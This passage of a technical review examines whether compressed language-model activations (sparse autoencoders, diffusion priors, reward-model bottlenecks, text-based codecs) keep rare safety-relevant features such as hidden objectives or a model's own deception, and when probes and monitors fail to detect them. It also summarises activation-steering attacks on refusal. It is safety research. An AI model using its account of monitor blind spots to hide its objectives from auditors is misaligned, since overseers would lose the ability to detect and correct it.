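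Fernando and Guitchounts experimented on the model itself by moving activations to other points in a two-dimensional space and checking whether later layers brought them back. The middle layers recovered best. But the space came from PCA rather than the autoencoder, and the researchers didn't run the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions or train probes on them. They also caution that the activations may have looked low-dimensional because encoding Wikipedia text is a fairly simple task.

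### A binary code that can list rare events

The codec in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* encodes each activation as binary units, four times as many as the activation has coordinates. Training penalises reconstruction error and the entropy of the units over a batch of 512 activations. A unit that is on for a share x of the batch adds −x log₂ x to the penalty, so a unit that is rarely on adds little.

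The codec stores an activation by listing only the units that differ from their usual value. A token with an unusual feature can therefore have a longer code than an ordinary token, which is necessary for reporting rare features in few bits on average (section 2).

On a small Llama model, this reduced 16.7 gigabytes of activations to between 141 and 270 megabytes. The squared error was low, but the average cosine similarity between originals and reconstructions was only 0.68 to 0.86, depending on the layer and the strength of the penalty. At 0.68, a reconstruction points about 47 degrees away from the original, which could easily change a frozen probe's output.

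It is also unclear whether training would give a rare feature its own unit. A feature active on one token in 10,000 appears in only about 5% of batches. Training also failed to exploit sparse structure in the similar codec that Kögler and colleagues analysed. The evaluation of the binary autoencoder counted only units with more than eight strong activations in the test text and didn't test whether any particular rare feature survived.

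### A diffusion model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models called Generative Latent Priors (GLPs), which have noise as their bottleneck instead of a short code. The researchers mixed each activation with random noise and trained a network to predict how to reverse the mixing, so that it learned which activations are typical. They trained the GLPs on one billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models processing web text.

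Their main application is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A strong push often produces activations unlike any the model normally has, and the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The GLP moves the altered activation back toward typical ones in four steps:

1. Subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Mix the result with an equal amount of random noise, z = 0.5h + 0.5ε, where h is the standardized activation and ε is the noise.
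3. Run the network 20 times, each time moving z a little in the predicted direction, until no noise is left.
4. Restore the original averages and standard deviations.

At the same level of fluency, the corrected activations expressed the intended concept more strongly.

The procedure can also encode and decode unaltered activations. When Luo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B's activations with the GLP's reconstructions, the model's average prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an SAE. Like the FVE, this average can hide the disappearance of a rare state.

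### Why a diffusion model might remove a rare state

In a noisy activation, an unusual value could come either from a rare feature or from the noise. An ideal denoiser would combine the evidence from the activation with the feature's prevalence in the training data. Let d be the feature's displacement divided by the standard deviation of the noise. When the feature is present, the noisy activation contributes on average d²/2 to the natural logarithm of the odds that it is present, and the feature's rarity subtracts about ln(1/p). The two balance when

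d = √(2 ln(1/p)).

For p = 0.0001, the balance point is about 4.3. In section 2's example, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the feature's displacement of 3 is about 19 times the standard deviation of the noise, and an ideal denoiser would keep it. Given the noisy activation, a feature a fifth as strong would typically have only about a 14% chance of being real, and the denoiser would usually remove it. Lowering the prevalence to one in a million raises the balance point only to 5.3, so whether an ideal denoiser keeps a feature depends much more on the feature's strength than on its exact prevalence.

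*DDGAD* (2026), which uses diffusion to find anomalies in graphs, derives the related result that the pull toward the main population depends on how common anomalies are near a given point. A high overall share of anomalies does not determine the pull by itself.

If a feature never occurs in the training data, p is zero, and an ideal denoiser would remove it, however strong. This could happen to a hidden objective that web text never activates. A real network only approximates the ideal, though, and a GLP doesn't remove everything unusual. When Luo and colleagues steered a chat model toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, at the same fluency the traits came through more strongly with the GLP's correction than without it.

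That result is encouraging, but the steering vectors were large. Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. In their evil persona examples, text steered with the correction at a strength of 3 was as fluent as text steered without it at a strength of 2. This may be because the correction removed part of the steering vector, but they didn't measure how much remained.

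Linear probes trained on the GLP's internal units had an average AUROC of 0.94 over 113 classification tasks, the same as probes on the original activations. But the GLP has 24 times as many internal units as the activation has coordinates, and the input in this test contained only 10% noise. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe would still work on the corrected activations.

The correction can also change unsteered activations. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that it shifted the protein property under study even at zero steering strength. Luo and colleagues found that a GLP trained on a base model raised the loss of the chat version by 0.086, rather than 0.051. This is consistent with the worry that a GLP alters what later training added. They list information loss as a limitation. No published experiment seems to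 have tested whether a GLP preserves a rare but genuine state.

### How much of a defect survives in images

The measurements closest to this question come from factory inspection. Some inspection systems use a diffusion model trained only on images of flawless products. The model reconstructs each new image, and the system flags defects where the reconstruction differs from the original. This works best when the defect is missing from the reconstruction, so researchers have a reason to measure how much of it survives.

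Zhang (2026), in *SurvAD*, shows that the surviving amount follows a simple rule. If the current image contains an amount a of the defect, and the network's prediction of the clean image keeps a share r of that, the amount after the next step is

ρa + (1 − ρ)ra,

where ρ is the ratio of the next noise level to the current one. Even if the prediction removes the defect completely, a share ρ of it remains after that step. The rule holds for any denoiser with this kind of sampler, and Luo and colleagues' sampler has the same form.

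In one detector, 34% of a typical artificial defect survived a single step and 58% survived five. For real defects, the figures were 59% and 79%. Zhang argues that more survives with more steps mostly because the network receives images unlike those it was trained on. In another detector, about 20% of the artificial defects survived.

A real network can therefore preserve much of a feature it has never encountered, whereas an ideal denoiser would remove it entirely. But the first detector kept normal detail better than defects at every noise level. At the highest level, its prediction kept 84% of a normal detail and 34% of a defect, so an average over normal detail would overstate how well unusual detail survives. Nobody appears to have measured these shares for concepts in a language model, and they could be quite different.

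The difference between an activation and its reconstruction can be a warning sign. Luo and colleagues suggest that a GLP's loss might flag unusual activations. This wouldn't help an investigator who had archived only the reconstructions, because measuring the difference requires the original activations.

### Information bottlenecks in reward models

The codecs described so far learn from activations alone, but a codec can also learn from labels, keeping what helps predict them and discarding the rest. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are an important case. They learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and they can pick up irrelevant patterns, such as a preference for long answers.

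Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, used an information bottleneck to reduce this problem. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) writes the general objective as

minimise −I(Z;R) + β I(X;Z),

where X is the input, Z the code and R the reward. I denotes mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the label. The second charges for everything the code retains about the input, and β sets the price.

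In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla examined what such a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data with several values of β, then trained SAEs on the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck. Spurious features disappeared completely, while safety-relevant features became weaker. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a standard model scored higher on average than the one with the best β. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised safety auditors with less general ability.

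A feature can also seem to vanish because the second SAE learned different latents by chance, as often happened when Yeung changed only the random seed. But this instability would probably affect spurious and safety-relevant features alike, so it doesn't easily explain why one group disappeared and the other only weakened.

The features that survived were probably common ones that helped predict the preference labels. Harmfulness is common in safety-oriented preference data and often determines which answer is better. We therefore can't infer how prevalence affects survival from Liu and Shukla's split into spurious and safety-relevant features.

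A simple calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose that two answers are otherwise equally likely to be the better one, and that a feature present in a share p of comparisons always settles which it is. Each time it occurs, it supplies one bit about the label, and reporting it takes about log₂(1/p) bits. An ideal bottleneck therefore keeps the feature only if

β log₂(1/p) < 1.

For p = 0.0001, the feature survives only if β is below about 0.075. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives InfoRM's recommended settings as a code of 128 numbers and a compression weight (β) of 0.1. At that weight, the feature would have to occur in at least one comparison in 1,000 to survive. Any positive β removes a feature that doesn't help predict the label, however common or strong the feature is.

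The same paper reports that when its researchers used InfoRM to train a model on mathematics, the model increasingly left out the required format for final answers, and its measured accuracy collapsed. This may be because the bottleneck discarded information about the format, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Searches for safety features in reward models can also depend on the labels. *SAFER* (2025) selects SAE latents whose activity differs strongly between preferred and rejected answers, then uses GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety. This method would probably miss a feature that seldom occurs in the preference data or occurs equally in preferred and rejected answers.

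### What label training does for rare features

When someone can label a feature, training on the labels has a clear advantage. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations after the first token to predict whether its answer will be harmful. At each layer, it trains a sparse linear classifier, keeps the coordinates with the largest weights, groups those that behave similarly, and replaces each group with its average. A small network makes the prediction from these averages. Across five benchmarks and two models, *ForeSight* had the best F1 in nine of ten comparisons, ahead of detectors that used the full activations.

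In one of these comparisons, harmful answers were rare. If F1 is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, the scores for Qwen3-8B on the HarmEval benchmark are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, only one of them harmful. ForeSight, which scored 83%, would have detected that answer and wrongly flagged one harmless answer. Labeling every answer harmless would have scored just under 50%. Few probe studies test a class as rare as 1%, but one harmful example is not enough to establish how well ForeSight detects rare cases.

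The advantage shrank when Wang and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on the other four. F1 then averaged 52% for Llama and 63% for Qwen, compared with 73% and 77% when training and test data came from the same benchmark. The compressed code may have lost signals needed for the other benchmarks, or the classifier may have learned patterns specific to its training data.

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) describes a nonlinear bottleneck that compresses activations before a second model estimates how typical they are. Although the method treats hallucinations as anomalies, it still needs labels, because training pushes activations from known hallucinations into regions that the second model rates as atypical. Activations from a new kind of deception might not end up in those regions.

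Training a codec on labels can be worse than training it on reconstruction for the hard case in section 2, a feature that nobody has named yet. A reconstruction loss gives at least some penalty for dropping such a feature whenever it changes the activation, while a loss on other labels penalizes dropping it only if it helps predict them.

### A model that still refuses after compression

A bottleneck can also preserve a model's safe behaviour while making the related feature harder for a probe to read. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) added a bottleneck to three chat models, halving the number of dimensions at one point. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. They aimed to block attacks that manipulate activations along a safety direction.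 Under such an attack, the altered Llama 2 still refused nearly all harmful requests, while the original refused almost none. The bottleneck helped only a little on Qwen2.

They also plotted the Llama model's activations along their first two principal components. In the original model, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters. Adding the bottleneck mixed these clusters, while the clusters for truthfulness and for emotion stayed separate. Adding a random projection inside the attention layers instead mixed the clusters for all three concepts, and the resulting model did very badly on some tasks that differed from its fine-tuning data, including mathematics and summarisation.

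The compressed representation must still have contained enough information to decide when to refuse, but this doesn't show that the original safety feature passed through unchanged. The fine-tuning data contained many harmful requests, so the model could have learned a new representation of harmfulness that fit through the bottleneck. For the same reason, the result is no evidence of whether a feature that was rare in training would survive compression.

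A plot of two components can't show whether a probe on all the coordinates would fail, and Teo and colleagues didn't report that test for safety. If such a probe did fail, the model would still act on a distinction that a linear monitor couldn't detect. Safe behavior in a compressed model therefore doesn't show that its monitors still work.

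## Sparse autoencoders on real language models

The bottlenecks in section 5 turn an activation into a shorter list of numbers that people usually can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns it into a longer list, almost all zeros, which an auditor may be able to interpret one latent at a time.

### How a longer code can take up less space

An SAE's encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The numbers that remain are the strengths of the active latents. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds them up. In the notation of *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models,

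f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The code f(x) typically has far fewer nonzero entries than the activation has coordinates, and only those entries need storing. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, identifying a latent takes 17 bits, and recording its strength takes perhaps 16 more. If 64 latents are active, the code takes 264 bytes, about 1/31 of the space needed for an activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers. Doubling the number of latents adds one bit per active latent, or 8 bytes per token.

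This format stores rare features efficiently. If the number of active latents can vary, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 takes 33 bits on that token and none on the others, an average of 0.0033 bits per token. That is about twice what the ideal list in section 2 needed to record only whether the feature was present. Storage is therefore no reason to leave rare features out of an SAE, but whether the SAE has latents for them depends on training.

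### Latents that are active on many tokens

An SAE can also learn a code that is hardly sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates. When 512 latents could be active at a time, many were active on a large share of tokens. The SAE had moved towards a solution like PCA, and its latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

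Sparser SAEs have some of these dense latents too. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the dense latents' directions from activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, so these probably reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training. Many of them come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so it takes two latents to represent both positive and negative values along one direction. Some dense latents track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others reconstruct the first principal component.

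The usual sparsity penalty does little to discourage dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). The penalty depends only on how many latents are active on average, so one latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to it as 5,000 latents each active on one token in 10,000. Adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency largely removed the dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

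Another remedy is to handle the dense part of the activation outside the SAE. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a 24-dimensional linear bottleneck alongside the SAE and summed the two outputs to reconstruct the activation. On Gemma 2 2B, this cut the number of dense latents by up to 84% and improved the performance of probes restricted to a few latents. It might also leave more latents for rare concepts.

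Removing the part that the bottleneck absorbed raised the model's prediction loss 7.5-fold, while removing the top 24 principal components raised it 2.8-fold. Removing the absorbed part also reduced the accuracy of sorting exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, whereas deleting 2,048 topic-related latents barely changed it. So even a common property can be present in an activation without depending on the latents that seem to represent it.

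### What the reconstruction leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how well the original activation predicts an SAE's error. They collected about 247,000 activations per model from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A second linear map, which predicted only the error's squared length, usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that squared length.

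Missing features would produce this kind of predictable error. If an SAE has no latent that covers a direction u, the error along u equals the activation's coordinate along u, which a linear map can predict perfectly. An SAE that made every latent slightly too weak would also produce predictable error, but Engels and colleagues found that this wasn't the main cause.

The unpredictable part of the error, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the SAEs got wider, when the number of active latents was fixed. Wider SAEs learn more features, so Engels and colleagues infer that the features still missing are mostly in the predictable part. When they trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. Yet both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to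 their size.

It isn't clear what the unpredictable part consists of. Some of it comes from the encoder choosing the wrong latents or strengths, but a slower method that searches for better ones reduced it only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more. Some of it may be structure that no sum of a few directions can describe.

As with the FVE, losing a rare feature would barely change any of these percentages. But if Engels and colleagues are right about the two parts, a rare feature without a latent belongs to the predictable part, and a large enough SAE could learn it.

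### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

The best evidence on how large the SAE would have to be comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each had an FVE of at least 0.65 and averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token.

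They then checked which concepts had latents. For each chemical element, city, animal and food on their lists, they gave the model a short prompt ending in its name and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. To estimate how common a concept was, they searched for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

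Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of latents in use).

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million in use. The thresholds were therefore about one in 1 million, one in 2.7 million and one in 12 million. Some of the latents counted as dead may have been rare, since a latent active on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million.

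The allocation model in section 3 gives a threshold of this form if a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion latents in use to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The training data would have to grow in proportion if each concept must appear in it some fixed number of times.

A concept can lack a latent even when the model can recall it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They also point out that a combination of other latents may still represent the concept in the reconstruction. For instance, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

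The threshold comes from concepts with unambiguous one-word names, so it may not apply to a hidden objective, which could take many forms. The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's own, so we can't tell whether rare concepts lacked latents because they seldom appeared in the SAEs' data or because the model represented them weakly.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs for image models on photographs of birds labelled with the birds' attributes. In one case, the latent that best matched "purple underparts" was a false match, since none of the four images retrieved for it showed a bird with that attribute. The attribute occurs in very few of the photographs, which is the paper's explanation for the lack of a dedicated latent.

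*C²R* (2026) studied absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one covers the same case. A latent for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake" if the SAE also has a latent for snakes. A general deception latent could miss particular kinds of deception in the same way. Across the 26 initial letters in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, absorption was no higher for rare letters than for common ones. The rates for Q, J and X were below 0.1, and absorption tended to rise with letter frequency (rank correlation 0.40). But even the rarest initial letters are common compared with the behaviour a safety monitor is meant to detect.

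### Probes restricted to a few latents

A probe might still recover a concept whose information is spread over several latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline was on the front page. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B.

Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation on each text's last token differed most between the two classes. The competing probes used the original activation and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each task, the researchers chose the probe with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes to find out whether adding them to the ordinary methods improved results.

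With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in three ways: cutting the training set to as few as two examples, changing the ratio between the classes, and flipping up to half of the training labels. They had expected SAEs to help because a probe with fewer, more meaningful inputs should need less data. On average, SAEs made no difference or reduced performance.

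The test with unequal classes comes closest to testing rare features, but the smaller class always made up at least 5% of the examples, which is 500 times the prevalence in section 2's example. The test also measured AUROC rather than recall at a strict threshold. More importantly, changing the class ratio made the concept rarer in the probe's training data, not in the SAE's. Someone who has few examples of a deceptive model should expect no help from an SAE, but the experiment can't show what happens when deception is rare in the SAE's own training data.

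SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers tested this on eight tasks, with changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't activate on the French phrase. The latent had appeared to represent a concept, but it depended on the English wording.

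Probes performed better when the SAE allowed more latents to be active at once and when the probes used more of those latents. The total number of latents mattered little. This suggests that the probes lost accuracy partly because they left out many weakly informative latents, so the tests don't measure how much information the whole code contains.

Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, about finding personal information in text, disagrees with the conclusion that many people have drawn from such tests. It argues that the tests mostly use clean labels and data that change little between training and use, so they may underestimate how well SAEs work in practice. However, Kantamneni and colleagues tested both wrong labels and changed data, and SAEs didn't come out ahead on average in either case.

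### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested reconstructions as well as latents by training probes to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with harmless instructions from another dataset. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some harmful requests and turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

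The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, different harmless transformations, and two jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

A linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent separated even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar test data, but were clearly worse out of distribution. The researchers had expected these smaller probes to do better out of distribution, because a probe with few inputs has less opportunity to learn misleading patterns.

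The most direct evidence about compression comes from probes that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstructions. Because these probes were refitted, they can use everything the decoder restores. Compared with a probe on the original activations, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 out of distribution. If these are differences in AUROC, the measure used for the original probe, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless request above a random harmful one rose from about 0.1% to about 5% out of distribution. Testing the SAE only on data like the probe's training set would have shown almost no loss.

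The SAE's training data made some difference. The original SAE was trained on ordinary pretraining text, which probably contains few jailbreak attempts. Fine-tuning it on the model's conversations reduced the out-of-distribution loss from 0.048 to 0.039 and closed about half of the gap between probes on latents and the linear probe. Smith and colleagues then added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them several times in some runs, but this did not significantly improve the results. If the SAE had failed mainly because harmful requests were rare in its training data, the added prompts should have helped, unless they were still too small a share of the total.

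They suggest several other explanations. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as one concept or a simple combination of a few. The SAE may miss some of the relevant directions, or it may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. They also report that researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

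### Combining latents across tokens

In an OpenAI study, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable result for SAEs. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents, 64 of them active per token, on GPT-4o. They compared it with ordinary probes on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews.

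The SAE method takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the passage and trains a probe on the 1,000 most informative latents. A second method, prompted probing, adds a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, then runs the model again and applies a linear probe to the last token. Both methods generally beat an ordinary probe on the last token. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples, and the SAE method caught up when there were many. On film reviews, the SAE method did worse than the ordinary probe when labels were scarce, probably because most of the useful information was already at the last token.

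SAE codes can't contain more information than the activations they come from, so the improvement must come from making the information easier to use. When Tillman and Mossing replaced the latents' final strengths with the values the encoder computes before setting most of them to zero, the SAE probes performed about equally well. The sparse step, which does the compressing, therefore had little effect on performance on these tasks. The improvement came mainly from collecting evidence from the whole passage, which an ordinary last-token probe doesn't do. Taking the highest value of each original coordinate across the passage made ordinary probes worse, because a single coordinate seldom represents anything specific.

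Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes benefited from combining information across tokens. On 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers trained the ordinary probes to learn which tokens to combine.

The two studies also agree about unfamiliar data. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, their SAE probes generalised worse than the ordinary probe, while prompted probes did well. The probes' results were more similar when they trained on single messages and tested on conversations.

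All the training sets were balanced, and the researchers chose harassment and violence partly because these had many positive examples. Someone who has kept only compressed activations also can't use prompted probing, which requires the original text and another run of the model.

### SAEs for a chosen domain

One could make the rare concept more common in an SAE's training data instead of making the SAE larger. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call the result a specialised SAE. In one experiment, they used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to search a large web dataset for similar passages, then fine-tuned an existing SAE for Gemma 2B on the resulting 13.9 million tokens. For a given number of active latents, the fine-tuned SAE's reconstructions of physics activations preserved the model's predictions better than those of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole dataset.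 Searching by meaning worked better than matching words, especially on physics text in a different format.

To study rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. They counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered clearly more of the rare tokens, and many of these were physics terms. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a latent can promote a word without reliably detecting the corresponding concept.

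They also changed the training objective. The usual objective is the average loss, while theirs is

(1/t) ln(average of e^(tL)),

where L is the loss on one token and t controls how much the worst tokens count. As t approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, and for very large t it approaches the largest loss. That is close to the limit on every token's error that would protect rare features in section 2.

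In that section's example, losing the feature adds 9 to the squared error on the tokens where it occurs. If all tokens otherwise had the same loss, with t = 1 each of these tokens would count about 8,100 times as much as an ordinary one. If the feature occurred on one token in 10,000, those tokens would receive about 45% of the total weight. In a real SAE, however, losses also vary for many other reasons. With an FVE of 0.65, the average error in the example would be 35, so tokens with unusually large errors could easily outweigh those with the rare feature. The objective also can't give the feature more weight in a training batch that doesn't contain it.

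The main practical test of specialised SAEs involved gender, a common feature in biographies. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses' using only male professors and female nurses, then removed latents related to gender so that the classifier would rely on profession instead. Specialised SAEs raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 12.5%, but later work found that simply deleting gendered words also did well on this task.

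Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, applied a similar idea to safety. They trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They then searched for relevant latents using 10,000 pairs of nearly identical queries, only one of which contained a sensitive concept. They counted a latent as relevant if it was active on enough of the queries with the concept and few of those without it, and used a language model to describe what each relevant latent responded to.

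The table gives results for SAEs with about 20,000 latents at one point in the model, where the vectors have 2,048 coordinates.

| Active latents per token | Mean squared error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety-related latents at all. Its reconstruction was nearly perfect, so the safety-related information must have been preserved, and a linear probe could probably have found it. But with 2,000 active latents for 2,048 coordinates, the SAE could reconstruct the activations without giving any concept its own latent. Selecting an SAE by reconstruction error would have meant selecting the one least useful to an auditor.

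Weng and colleagues say the decline occurs because safety concepts occupy a small part of the activation space, so a denser SAE uses its latents for more frequent concepts. That may be true, but latents for ordinary concepts might have disappeared too, as happened in the dense GPT-2 SAEs. Weng and colleagues also selected the SAEs' training data for safety concepts, so those concepts weren't rare in it.

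Even the latents they found missed some relevant cases. They asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and tracked three latents related to adult content. The model consistently described onlyfans.com as an adult site, but the three latents hardly responded to it. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, among the topics they have yet to cover. Building a specialised SAE for it would first require examples of it in text.

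### Finding concepts nobody has named

Some defenders of SAEs reply that classifying known concepts is the wrong test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified in advance. They accept that an SAE's code contains less information than the activation and that simple probes usually do better on known concepts. But a probe needs labelled examples, while an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts without them. Their examples include finding the concepts that predict whether people click on a headline and those a model represents while it plans a line of poetry. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, likewise says that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery.

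Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, makes a related objection to the DeepMind experiments. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not give better probes than the original activations. Poor results from probes on a few latents therefore don't show that the SAE has lost anything. This is a good point about those probes, but it doesn't explain the loss that Smith and colleagues measured on full reconstructions, because a perfect SAE would have had no such loss.

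There is some evidence that SAEs help with discovery. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests activated on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text whose activations conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models, voting on 1,000 sentences, judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong.

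However, simpler methods often find the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the grammar errors with logistic regression. In another dataset, a latent that responded to punctuation led them to notice that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They could have found this by running an ordinary probe over general text and checking where it responded most strongly. Marks adds that searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for SAEs in an audit of a model with a hidden objective.

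These discoveries also involved patterns that were common in the data under study. Discovering a rare concept is harder because the SAE first needs a latent for it. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a concept that occurs on one token in 10 million needs an SAE with roughly 10 million latents in use. An auditor then needs examples of text that activates the latent, and collecting 20 would take about 200 million tokens of similar text. Finally, the auditor has to pick this latent out of millions. A latent that matters in one SAE also may not reappear in another trained with a different random seed.

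Comparing suspicious transcripts with ordinary ones would make the search much easier, since the auditor could start with the latents that differ most. But this only works if the SAE has a suitable latent and its description is accurate. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but an auditor searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it because its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

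Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. These concepts are common in human writing, so we would expect a large SAE to have latents for them under the frequency rule. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. An SAE could have a clear latent for stories about deception but none for a model's own attempts to deceive, which might be very rare in the SAE's training data.

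## Text explanations as the compressed form

An SAE can describe an activation only with the latents it has learned, and it is unlikely to learn a latent for a concept missing from its training data. English already has words for deception, sabotage and hidden objectives, so a codec that compresses activations into English might name such a concept even if it never occurred in the codec's own training data. This would require the language models inside the codec to connect the words with the right activations.

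### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of an NLA from copies of the model they are studying. The encoder, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and writes a description. The decoder, called the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original.

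A plain copy of the model can't do this because it has never had an activation as an input token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

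Reinforcement learning then improves the pair without further examples of good descriptions. Each description z of an activation h earns the reward

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to get closer to h. A penalty on departing from the initial verbalizer helps keep the text readable. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, up to the 0.6 to 0.8 mentioned in section 1.

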